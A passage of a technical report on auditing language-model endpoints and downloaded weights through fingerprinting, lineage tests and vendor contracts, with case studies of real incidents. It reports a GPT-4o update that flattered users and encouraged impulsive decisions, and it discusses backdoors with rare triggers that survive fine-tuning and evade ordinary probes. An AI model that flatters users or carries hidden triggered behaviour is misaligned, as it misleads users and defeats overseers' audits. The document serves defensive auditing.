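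An audit can give very good evidence that a single endpoint's behaviour changed on a certain date or does not match a particular reference. Agreement between tests that rely on different signals can narrow down the cause, as it did for the DeepSeek-Reasoner endpoints. But an audit can't establish who made the change or why, or whether anyone meant to deceive the customer. Someone with access to the provider's systems or records has to explain that.

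## Incidents whose cause became known

Providers sometimes explain what caused an incident, which makes it possible to check whether a fingerprint could have detected it. In two cases, a monitor raised an alarm and information from the company supported it. In the other cases, users or staff noticed the problem without a fingerprint. Knowing the cause makes it easier to name a probe that would have worked.

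### Two alarms that companies confirmed

Chauvin and colleagues matched one of the lasting changes that B3IT found on live endpoints to a public changelog. On 29 January 2026, the host Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many parameters. Chauvin and colleagues call the new model "entirely different", while Together AI describes it as "same lineage" in its list of redirects. The company's policy is to redirect customers automatically only for modest upgrades, and to give them two weeks to switch themselves if behaviour or price changes a lot.

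B3IT correctly detected the change, but a complete model swap is easy to detect. Together AI's changelog also revealed it sooner, because the researchers' rule required four days of altered answers. B3IT flagged DeepSeek-V3-0324 on two other hosts, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that these changes may be related to Together AI's redirect of the same model on 23 January, but this is a guess, since Together AI's changelog doesn't document what the other hosts did.

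In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at the host Parasail. Parasail told Leshin and colleagues that a machine had failed and that it had moved to a different hardware provider. Customers had no obvious way to know this. Nothing suggests that the weights changed. Leshin and colleagues do not report how long the change lasted or how many other alarms they asked companies about.

### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

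In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and found three faults, which Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes:

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, when the fix began to roll out |
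| Wrong characters appeared in answers | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 28 August (Opus) or 2 September (Sonnet) |
| The likeliest token sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to 4 September (Haiku) or 12 September (Opus) |

Anthropic sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which it had configured for very long inputs. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent more short requests to these servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

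For an auditor, this is a dilution problem, because only some requests were misrouted. When 0.8% were misrouted, an audit of 200 requests would have had a 20% chance of containing none of them. At 16%, an audit of 80 requests would have contained about 13, but the IRIS audit in section 4 missed many dilutions of 10% to 20% at that sample size. Anthropic's misrouted answers were probably harder to distinguish, because they still came from Sonnet 4, whereas the IRIS dilutions used a different model. A fingerprint might have detected the misrouting in the worst hours but would almost certainly have missed it in the first three weeks.

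The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, follow-ups tended to go there too. The fault therefore affected nearly every answer for a user whose conversation was stuck on a wrong server. An auditor who sent all 80 probes in one conversation during the worst hour would have had roughly an 84% chance of seeing only correct servers. Sending probes in separate conversations gives a much better estimate of the share of requests that went to wrong servers.

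A program that counts unexpected characters could have detected the wrong characters, such as Thai words in the middle of an English answer, without a reference for comparison. Anthropic has since added such a test. Long answers would have worked far better than the one-token probes that most cheap monitors use. Anthropic has not published the real rate of corruption, but if the fault affected one token in 100,000, a set of 800 one-token answers would have less than a 1% chance of containing an example, while 800 answers of 500 tokens each would have a 98% chance.

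The dropped token came from a fast, approximate method for finding the likeliest tokens, which failed only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The best probe would have been a question with a near-certain answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", repeated at different times of day. Even a few wrong answers would have been strong evidence of a fault. B3IT would probably have done badly here, because when two tokens are tied and one is dropped, the model returns the other, which is already in the baseline.

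Anthropic's own evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. Synthetic probes don't require access to user conversations. The company said it would begin running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

Customers could also have compared platforms. The wrong characters and the dropped tokens did not affect Claude on Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, and misrouting on Bedrock peaked at 0.18%. Hosts differ anyway, so a gap between two platforms would have been weak evidence of a fault, but it would have been a good reason to investigate if it had first appeared on 25 August.

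### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Many users reported this behaviour before OpenAI withdrew the update (VentureBeat, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and the model's name stayed the same throughout.

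The update involved new training, so the weights changed, and a sensitive change detector with access to the updated model would very likely have flagged it. A monitor might not have had that access, because OpenAI describes an update to the model in ChatGPT, and a probe of a dated version through the API could have found nothing. The four-day rule that Chauvin and colleagues used with B3IT could also easily have missed the update, because everyone had the new version for only about three days.

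An alarm would also not have shown that the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in under a year, and a general fingerprint could not have distinguished this one from a harmless one. Detecting the sycophancy would have required a score for it, such as how warmly the model praises a set of plainly bad plans. A betting test like the one by Richter and colleagues could then track that score. OpenAI had no such evaluation in its release process. Its other evaluations and its trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but the company released it anyway.

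A fingerprint would more certainly have been useful after the rollback, because anyone with a baseline from before 24 April could have checked whether the old behaviour had returned. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that researchers who had evaluated GPT-4o a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

### Altered instructions for Grok

In 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, had three incidents that came from its instructions rather than from new weights.

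In February, someone at xAI added an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users found it by reading the system prompt, which xAI let them see. xAI's Igor Babuschkin said the company removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). Monitors could have asked the model who spreads misinformation and compared its answers with earlier ones, but reading the prompt was quicker and also revealed the cause.

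On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, an unauthorised change to the prompt made Grok bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users noticed quickly. xAI posted an explanation the next day, which VentureBeat reproduces, but it does not include the time of the repair. Almost any set of ordinary questions would have exposed the change if someone had read the answers. xAI then began publishing its prompts on GitHub and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

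A third incident followed on 7 July, when Grok produced extremist posts and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update had reintroduced old instructions about how the bot should treat users' posts, and the update was live for 16 hours. In another part of the statement, quoted by Wccftech, xAI said the cause was upstream of the bot and independent of the underlying language model. A customer who probed that model through xAI's API would therefore probably have seen nothing unusual. To detect the problem, the customer would have had to probe the bot on X, preferably by replying to other people's posts, and a daily check could have missed the 16-hour period entirely.

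### Claude Code in 2026

The difference between a model and the product built on it mattered again in spring 2026, when users complained for weeks about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the product. The API was unaffected, so even a perfect fingerprint of the API would have shown no change. Probes sent through Claude Code could have found all three:

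| Change | Dates in 2026 | Probe that could have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Time or tokens spent on a fixed hard problem |
| After an idle hour, the program deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | A question about an earlier decision, asked after an hour's pause |
| A new instruction limited most final answers to 100 words | 16 to 20 April | Length of answers |

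Anthropic had explained the lower default in an in-product message, so only its effect on quality surprised people. The deletion of earlier reasoning was a bug, and fingerprinting tests that start a new conversation for every probe could not have triggered it.

How easily a customer could have detected the word limit depends on what they measured. Anthropic's tests before release found no problem, and a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. If that means a fall from 80% to 77% correct, a customer would need nearly 3,000 problems before the change and as many after it to detect the fall with 80% power. Counting the words in each answer would probably have revealed the limit within a few dozen answers.

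### Announced rerouting in 2026

Developers now openly send some requests to a different model from the one the customer chose. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated checks on GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, route traffic that looks like a cyberattack to the less capable GPT-5.2. It says the checks sometimes flag legitimate work. In most of its programs, OpenAI introduced the rerouting before the notices to users. On 12 February 2026, a user reported in the forum thread *Ask HN* (2026) that they had noticed slower and different answers, switched on logging and found GPT-5.2 in the field that names the model.

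At the time, OpenAI applied these checks largely to whole accounts. An identity test would have detected the complete substitution only if it was run from a flagged account, so an outside auditor with a clean account would have found nothing. OpenAI planned to move to checks on single requests, which harmless probes would not trigger. Under either system, reading the model field takes less work than fingerprinting, as long as the provider fills it in honestly.

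Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a restriction that users could not see. Safeguards weakened its answers to requests about developing frontier language models, though the model itself stayed the same. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. People learned of the restriction from a paragraph in the 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, and Anthropic promised within about a day to make it visible.

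No change detector could have found this restriction, because it was there from the first day. Random sampling would also have been impractical, since at 0.03% an auditor needs about 10,000 typical requests for a 95% chance of including even one affected request. A targeted test could have presented the same programming task twice, once as part of training a language model and once as part of a weather forecast, and compared the quality of the code. Anthropic had chosen hidden safeguards partly because of such tests. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them.

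Visible fallback can also mislead an audit. At its release, Fable 5 passed flagged biology and cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Classifier Fallback & Billing*. Anthropic later named Opus 5 as the fallback for biology. After such a change, a different model could answer the same biology probe even though Fable 5 itself was unchanged. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can cause a fallback, because the checks also cover files and search results. LLMmap's queries include harmful requests, which might trigger these checks and make an honest endpoint look as if it had substituted another model. Auditors should record the model named in each response and analyse fallback answers separately.

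Resellers also reroute requests when a supplier's service fails. On 20 July 2026, the company that supplied GPT-5.3-Codex to GitHub's Copilot assistant began returning errors, and GitHub automatically sent traffic elsewhere. GitHub's *Disruption with GPT 5.3 Codex* (2026) first mentions the rerouting at 16:39 UTC and reports the incident over at 18:37. GitHub didn't say whether the requests went to another host of the same model or to a different model. An identity test during those two hours might have shown which, but a daily test would probably have missed the incident.

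### Why these cases give no detection rate

The share of these incidents that a fingerprint would have caught is not a reliable measure of its success rate, because an incident becomes known only if someone notices it and the provider decides to explain it, and both are more likely for some changes than for others.

Suppose providers make 100 changes, 10 large and 90 small, and a monitor catches every large one but only a fifth of the small ones. Its true detection rate is 28%. If providers disclose five large changes and five small ones, the monitor will typically have caught six of those ten, or 60%, more than double its true rate.

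The bias can also go the other way. Anthropic's faults and the GPT-4o update became public incidents because they had passed the companies' own tests, so similar tests may find them unusually hard to catch. A host that secretly serves a cheaper model to save money has a strong incentive not to publish a postmortem, and nobody knows how many such cases exist. Even a public scandal may not lead to a technical explanation. After reports in late December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, authorities in Europe and the United States took action, but Ristea and Mavroudis found it was still unclear which version had produced the images.

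Of the eight confirmed changes that B3IT detected, Chauvin and colleagues could match only one directly to a public record. The other seven may be just as real, since many hosts publish no changelog.

Retirement notices would allow a fairer test, because they give the date of a change in advance. For example, Databricks announced that from 19 November 2026 it would redirect calls for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Researchers could start monitoring every endpoint with such a notice before the date, then count how many redirects they detect and how many they miss. The test would exclude hosts that refuse requests for retired models, as Nebius (2026) does, because an error message makes the change obvious. This would measure the actual detection rate, but only for announced replacements of one model by another.

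## Checking downloaded pre-trained models

Customers who download a model and run it on their own machines have to find out whether the file is genuine, what the publisher made the model from, and whether it contains harmful behaviour that nobody has noticed. They don't have to worry that a host will replace the model.

### Hashes and signatures

Comparing a file's hash with the published one (section 1) detects a faulty download or an altered copy on another site. An intruder who takes over the developer's page can defeat this check by replacing both the file and the published hash.

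A digital signature solves this problem. The developer uses a private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file. The customer has to get the public key from a source the intruder doesn't control, and anyone who steals the private key can sign an altered file that will pass the check. The signature should also cover the other files that affect the model's behaviour, such as the tokenizer, the configuration file and the template that wraps each prompt.

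The customer can then repeat the hash check each time it loads the model. This will reveal any later change to the stored files and is much simpler than a behavioural test.

Neither a hash nor a signature shows whether the publisher described the model truthfully. Cisco warns that a publisher can claim to have trained a model from scratch when it is a modified copy of someone else's. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that fingerprinting helped reveal that a student group at Stanford had plagiarised the model MiniCPM. If the students had signed their copy, the signature would have been valid. Comparing hashes wouldn't have exposed the copying either, because any fine-tuning changes the hash. To find out what a model came from, the customer needs a lineage test.

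### A test of descent

The provenance test by Nikolić and colleagues, which section 1 introduced, uses only a model's output, so it works on both hosted and downloaded models. Call the suspected descendant *g* and its supposed parent *f*. With T random prompts at temperature zero, the share on which their first tokens agree is

μ = (1/T) Σ_j 1{*f*(*x_j*) = *g*(*x_j*)}

The test also calculates this share, μ_i, for *g* and each of *m* control models. For each control, the null hypothesis is

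H₀: μ ≤ μ_i

which means that *g* agrees with *f* no more often than with the control. The test must reject this for every control.

Suppose *g* agrees with *f* on 45% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest of ten controls on 38%. The gap is about 3.2 times its standard error, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0007. The other controls agree with *g* less often, so their p-values are even lower and the test indicates descent. If the closest control agreed with *g* on 43%, the p-value would be 0.18 and the test would not indicate descent.

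The test also adjusts for making several comparisons. With *m* comparisons, the smallest p-value must be at most α/*m*, the next at most α/(*m* − 1), and so on up to α for the largest, where α is 5%. This is stricter than necessary, because the test already requires every comparison to succeed. If *g* really agrees with one of the controls as often as with *f*, the chance of a false report is at most 5% even without the adjustment.

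If the customer has no particular parent in mind, the test finds which of the candidates and controls agrees with *g* most often. It reports that model as the parent if that model is a candidate and its lead over every other model is significant.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this version on two collections of popular models from Hugging Face. One had 10 pre-trained models and 100 derived from them, with 1 to 4 billion parameters each. The other had 57 pre-trained and 383 derived models, all with less than 1 billion parameters. Precision is the share of reported descents that were correct, and recall is the share of real descents that the test found:

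| Prompts per model | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts raises recall but lowers precision. The 5% limit covers only errors from the random choice of prompts. Two models trained on similar data may really agree with each other more often than either agrees with the controls, even if neither descends from the other. With enough prompts, the test will detect that similarity and wrongly report it as descent.

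The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and programming models. If *g* writes code and none of the controls does, an unrelated programming model can look like its parent. If one of the controls is a descendant of *f*, the true parent can look unrelated, because that control may agree with *g* almost as often as *f* does. A customer should therefore choose controls with the same purpose as *f* but a separate origin.

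The true parent had the highest agreement with its descendant in 93% of cases for the larger models and 89% for the smaller ones. These figures are upper limits on recall, and with 3,000 prompts the test came close, reaching 89% and 82%. Checking a single named parent is easier, and precision on that task was close to 100%. Choosing prompts on which the known models disagree reduced the number needed from 3,000 to 500 without losing accuracy, but the formal 5% guarantee then no longer applies. The researchers didn't test models whose makers had tried to hide their origin.

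### Newer methods on a shared benchmark

Shao and colleagues built a benchmark called LeaFBench to compare lineage tests. It contains 149 versions of models from families such as Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. These cover 13 kinds of modification, including fine-tuning, merging (combining the weights of several models), quantization and added system prompts.

*LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fingerprint that works for models with different architectures and vocabularies. The method gives each model 600 prompts from six standard datasets, converts the answers into numbers with an embedding model, and joins the results into one long list. Multiplying this list by a random matrix gives a much shorter one, the model's "DNA". A classifier trained on pairs of models whose relationship is known then predicts whether two models are related.

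The random matrix works because of a theorem called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. If *d* is the distance between two models' long lists, the distance between their short lists will very probably lie between *c*₁*d* and *c*₂*d*. For K models, the short list needs a length of the order of

((*c*₂ + *c*₁) / (*c*₂ − *c*₁))² × log K

The list's length grows with the logarithm of K, so going from 305 models to 3 million makes it about 2.6 times as long. The theorem guarantees that models with similar answers get similar DNA, but not that they are related.

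Wu and colleagues tested the classifier on 83 documented pairs of relatives and 83 random pairs that they treated as unrelated. The AUROC was between 0.98 and 0.99, depending on the embedding model. Each test set had only about 33 pairs, a fifth of the total, so one mistake changes the accuracy by three percentage points. Random pairs are also easy to recognise as unrelated, because they often differ in size, age and purpose.

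The method did less well when Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, ran it on LeaFBench. Their own method, SetPrint, looks at how a model's answers change when the prompt contains spelling mistakes. They take the beginnings of four programming problems and make four misspelt versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. Each model answers every version ten times, which takes 200 answers in all. An embedding model converts the answers into numbers, and the difference between the average answer to a misspelt prompt and to the original gives a direction of change, *r_i*. The score for a source model S and a target model T is

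τ = (1/K) Σ_i (*r_i*^S − *r̄*^S) · (*r_i*^T − *r̄*^T)

where K is 16, the number of misspelt prompts, and *r̄* is a model's average change. Subtracting the average removes the part of the reaction that is the same for every misspelling. The score is high if particular misspellings affect both models in the same way.

Han and colleagues compared SetPrint with several other methods on LeaFBench. They ran LLM DNA themselves and took the figures for the other rival methods from *Reading Between the Lines*, which introduced ZeroPrint. REEF needs access to the inside of the model, while the others use only its text output. The last column gives the share of derived models that each method finds when its false-positive rate is at most 1%:

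| Method | AUROC | Derived models found |
|---|---|---|
| REEF | 0.896 | 63% |
| LLM DNA | 0.806 | 29% |
| SetPrint | 0.776 | 40% |
| ZeroPrint | 0.720 | 37% |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.661 | 33% |
| LLMmap | 0.632 | 25% |

LLM DNA has a higher AUROC than SetPrint but finds fewer derived models at a low false-positive rate, and the second measure matters more to a customer who wants few false accusations. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 models, and 50 of them are derived from a model with a known flaw. At a 1% false-positive rate, SetPrint would find about 20 of the 50 and REEF about 32, and each would wrongly flag nine or ten of the other 950. None of these methods finds enough derived models to replace an inventory that records where each model came from.

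A customer who has the supposed parent's weights can design prompts for it. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this, called LLMPrint. It picks random pairs of tokens and searches for prompts that make the parent slightly more likely to start its answer with one token in each pair than the other. A descendant should keep many of these preferences, while an unrelated model should match them mostly by chance. If unrelated models had a 50% chance of matching each of 100 preferences, about one in 25,000 would match 70 or more. Real unrelated models may share some preferences with the parent, so Hu and colleagues test such models to set the threshold for identifying a descendant.

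LLMPrint had a high detection rate and almost no false positives on 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantized descendants of five models. The descendants it missed had usually lost much of their general ability. LLMPrint can rely on slight preferences after fine-tuning, even though the ties that B3IT uses (section 3) break easily, because a descendant only needs to keep more of its parent's preferences than unrelated models share. B3IT checks for any break in a tie.

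### Comparing the weights

A customer who has both models' weights can compare them directly. Developers usually start training from random weights, so two models trained separately have almost uncorrelated weights even if their design is the same. Fine-tuning typically changes the weights only a little, so a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to those of the model it came from.

Cisco's open-source Model Provenance Kit first compares two models' configuration files, which takes milliseconds. If the result is unclear, it compares their weights. It measures five properties of the weights, including how the numerical representations of tokens lie relative to one another and how strongly corresponding layers correlate, and combines them into a score between 0 and 1. The kit also compares the tokenizers but leaves them out of the score, because unrelated models often share one, as StableLM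 and Pythia do. Configuration files are weak evidence for the same reason. Cisco notes that models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use the same building blocks.

In Cisco's own test, the kit misclassified 4 of 111 pairs of models. It made no mistakes on ordinary fine-tuning and quantization, or on models that another organisation had modified and renamed. The four errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers or rebuilding its vocabulary. If all four were missed matches, as the description suggests, the kit identified 51 of 55 related pairs and wrongly linked none of the 56 unrelated ones. With so few unrelated pairs, the true false-positive rate could still be about 5%.

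Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its neurons without changing its answers, which defeats a position-by-position comparison of the weights. *AWM* compares weight matrices using the linear assignment problem, the standard problem of finding the best one-to-one matching between two sets. Such a matching can reverse the reordering.

### Qwen ancestry in NVIDIA's models

*Models don’t have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), published in August 2026 by Cisco and the company VAIL, examined whether a model's ancestry is still detectable after another company trains it further and releases it under a new name. The study used NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own weights. NVIDIA had documented this ancestry publicly, so the study did not uncover any undeclared parents.

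The researchers compared weights with Cisco's kit and behaviour with VAIL's fingerprint. VAIL's method analyses the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens, so it needs more than the text of the answers. For each Nemotron model, the researchers took the 15 most similar of the 184 models in Cisco's catalogue and the 100 most similar of the 1,159 in VAIL's, then counted how many in each group were Qwen models.

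| Documented origin of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order the documentation predicts, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.00001 for weights and 0.00002 for behaviour). The models NVIDIA built on its own weights resemble Qwen more in behaviour than in weights. One possible reason is that NVIDIA trained them on text written by Qwen models, but Chang and colleagues could not rule out other explanations, such as differences between the catalogues.

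These averages are a poor guide to any individual model. Measured by weights, the Qwen share of neighbours ranged from 7% to 33% both for the models built on Qwen and for those built on NVIDIA's own weights. Measured by behaviour, it ranged from 0% to 54% for the Qwen-based models and from 1% to 38% for the NVIDIA-based ones. A customer who wants to know whether a particular model descends from Qwen should compare it directly with the suspected Qwen parent.

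Chang and colleagues require documentation that names the parent, verification of the weights or an authoritative outside analysis before they conclude that one model descends from another. They do not treat similarity alone as proof. Cisco's summary of the study recommends investigating further when fingerprints match. It also warns against inferring a model's origin from its publisher's country, since a model from an American company may have a Chinese parent.

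### Traces of the chips

Weights can also contain evidence of the hardware used to make a model. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported such evidence for six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. The United States restricts exports of Blackwell chips to China.

The method looks for traces of the random numbers from which training started. These numbers depend on the seed and the type of chip. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced the traces. In a search that large, the best match by chance would be about 8 standard deviations above the average. The strongest matches for the six models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above the average. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose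 developers had disclosed their hardware.

The match is very strong evidence that Blackwell chips, or something that produces the same numbers, generated the initial weights. Unemployment Labs found only one alternative, specially configured AMD hardware, which it ruled out for one DeepSeek model and considers very unlikely for the other five. It is reasonable to infer that the same chips did the training, but the match doesn't prove it. The match also doesn't show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke export rules.

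The same traces can help show whether one model descends from another. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro started from the same seed as Kimi K3, so it may be K3 with further training. A shared seed is weaker evidence of descent than closely matching weights, because two developers could choose the same seed independently.

### Hidden behaviour and backdoors

A fingerprint can show that a model hasn't changed since the baseline was recorded, but not that it is safe, because the model may already have had a backdoor then. A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe either, because a developer can sign a model without knowing that it contains a backdoor.

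Ordinary probes are very unlikely to trigger a rare backdoor. If one prompt in a million sets it off, the chance that 800 independent prompts include at least one of these is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^800 ≈ 0.08%

The customer would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance that at least one contains the trigger. Repeating the same 800 prompts every day doesn't help, because repetition can't add a trigger that they lack. Even 3 million prompts may not be enough if someone chose a trigger phrase because it never appears in normal use.

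A backdoor added after the baseline is easier to notice. For a downloaded model, the hash of the stored file will change. For a hosted model, a sensitive change detector may raise an alarm even without the trigger (section 3), though it would not identify the change as a backdoor.

Fine-tuning a downloaded model does not reliably remove a backdoor. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which Kurita and colleagues (2020) found that backdoors could survive fine-tuning, and Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that they could also survive reinforcement learning and training against adversarial prompts. Cheng and colleagues (2024) showed that a backdoor can pass from one model to another trained on its outputs. Researchers built the backdoors deliberately in all three cases, so the results show that backdoors can persist but not how often they do.

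Dedicated backdoor scans search for the trigger instead of waiting for an ordinary prompt to contain it. A customer with the weights could try every possible one-token trigger, since a model like Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At 1,000 prompts per second, this would take about two minutes. Trying every pair of tokens would take about six months, and every sequence of three more than 60,000 years. Scans therefore need shortcuts. Some use the weights to steer the search towards inputs that sharply change the model's answers, and others look for unusual patterns in its internal calculations.

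A scan can find a backdoor that ordinary probes would miss, and a working trigger is direct evidence of it, which the customer can check. A clean result is much weaker evidence, because researchers normally develop and test scans on backdoors they planted themselves, and an attacker may use a different kind. If a scan finds a backdoor, lineage tests can help the customer decide which of its other models to scan first. Those models still need their own scans, because a descendant may not inherit every behaviour of its parent.

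## Using fingerprints in vendor risk management

Vendor risk management is the work an organisation does to limit the harm its suppliers can cause. It covers choosing a supplier, agreeing a contract, checking the service while it is in use, and finding a replacement if the service is no longer good enough.

The usual service measures don't show whether a hosted model has changed. Leshin and colleagues point out that an endpoint can be up and fast while its answers drift in format or tone, which can break the programs and safety filters that process them. A fingerprint adds a measure of behaviour to the reports on speed and errors that customers already collect.

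### What regulators expect

Banking is a useful example of how fingerprints might fit existing rules because US bank regulators have written guidance on both suppliers and models. In *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), which covers suppliers of every kind, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC ask banks to match their checks to the risk. The guidance covers planning, due diligence and selection, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring, and termination, according to Reg Report's *Guidance for risk management in third party relationships issued by agencies* (2023). It may soon change, as the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced a new proposal in September. Comments are open until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance*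 (2026).

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three agencies issued in April 2026, calls it sound practice to monitor a vendor's model and compare its results with actual outcomes, to check that it is still accurate, reliable and fit for purpose. It doesn't mention fingerprinting or call for vendors to give notice of changes. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, so it covers a vendor's credit-scoring model but not a hosted language model. The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The OCC's bulletin to banks, *Model Risk Management* (2026), says the agencies also plan to ask for information on banks' use of generative AI.

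In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, filled part of this gap by giving its examiners a framework for AI that applies mainly to generative models and agents (OCC, 2026). A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explains that a bank may reassess each use of AI when a material change occurs, and may adapt its checks to how much it relies on third-party or continuously updated models. The framework creates no new requirements. A bank can reassess after a change only if it knows about it, and with a hosted model it has to hear from the vendor or find out for itself.

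General AI laws put most of their duties on developers. Ristea and Mavroudis write that the EU's AI Act requires developers to document their models and provides for ongoing audits where the risk is high, while California's SB 53 requires them to disclose and justify any "substantial modification". A bank that buys access to a model through a separate host also needs to know what the host has changed, so its contract should require the host to disclose changes.

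### Bound and unbound claims

A bank that tests a model for safety wants to rely on the result for months. Whether it can depends on a distinction that Ristea and Mavroudis draw between bound and unbound claims. A claim such as "this model refuses to reveal customers' data" has two parts: that some configuration passed the test, and that later requests to the same name reach that configuration. Let *r*(*i*; *c*) be the configuration that a name *i* leads to in a context *c*, such as a particular time, region or account. The name is stable over a set of contexts C if

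*r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in C

where *s* is a single configuration. A safety claim about *i* is bound for use in C if the name is stable over C and still leads to a working system. Otherwise it is unbound.

An unbound claim may be true of the configuration the bank tested, but nobody can later identify that configuration. Suppose the model refuses 98 of 100 attempts to extract customers' data in January and 91 of 100 in June. If the claim is bound, the drop must be due to chance or to a difference in how the bank ran the two tests. If it is unbound, the model may also have changed, and the bank can't tell which explanation is right. January's result is then no longer a reason to trust the model customers are using in June.

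Binding a claim to a specific model doesn't make the claim correct, because the safety test behind it may be poor. A test run from a developer's account in the United States also doesn't cover a live service in Germany if the provider serves the two differently. Similarly, a test of a model on its developer's own service doesn't automatically cover the same model on another host.

Ristea and Mavroudis say that an auditor who can't recognise the tested system must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every request as possibly going to an untested system. A fingerprint offers a third option, which is to check whether the endpoint still behaves like the tested system. A match is less certain than a matching hash, but the bank can estimate how much it lowers the chance that the system has changed. Suppose an endpoint changes once a year on average, so the chance of a change in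 any one month is about 8%. If a test catches 90% of changes and has a 1% false-positive rate, a pass at the end of the month lowers that chance to just under 1%. For a kind of change that the test catches only 10% of the time, which is realistic for some 8-bit quantization, a pass lowers the chance only to about 7%.

### Choosing a supplier

A bank that wants to use a hosted open-weight model to summarise customers' complaints should check who the seller is before it compares any answers. Zhang and colleagues distinguish documented sales channels from shadow APIs by features such as a verifiable company, a public account of where requests go, terms of service and corporate invoices. The bank has little reason to trust a promise about model versions if it can't identify the company making the promise.

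Fingerprints can then help compare the remaining hosts. Leshin and colleagues publish their monitor's results on a website, Stability Arena, which shows how often each endpoint has changed. It also lists a divergence ratio for each host, which is the distance between the host's answers and the pooled answers of the model's other hosts, divided by the median host's distance. A host with a ratio of 2 is twice as far from the rest as the median host is.

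A high ratio justifies questioning a host but not rejecting it, because if most hosts serve a quantized version, the one that serves the original weights will look like the outlier. The weights are public, so the bank can check which hosts serve the originals by comparing each host with a local copy.

### Contract terms

A fingerprint can show that an endpoint has changed, but the contract determines whether the vendor was allowed to change it. Four terms matter most:

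| Term | What to agree | What a fingerprint can check |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | The exact weights, and an error message instead of a redirect when the vendor retires them | Whether behaviour still matches the accepted version |
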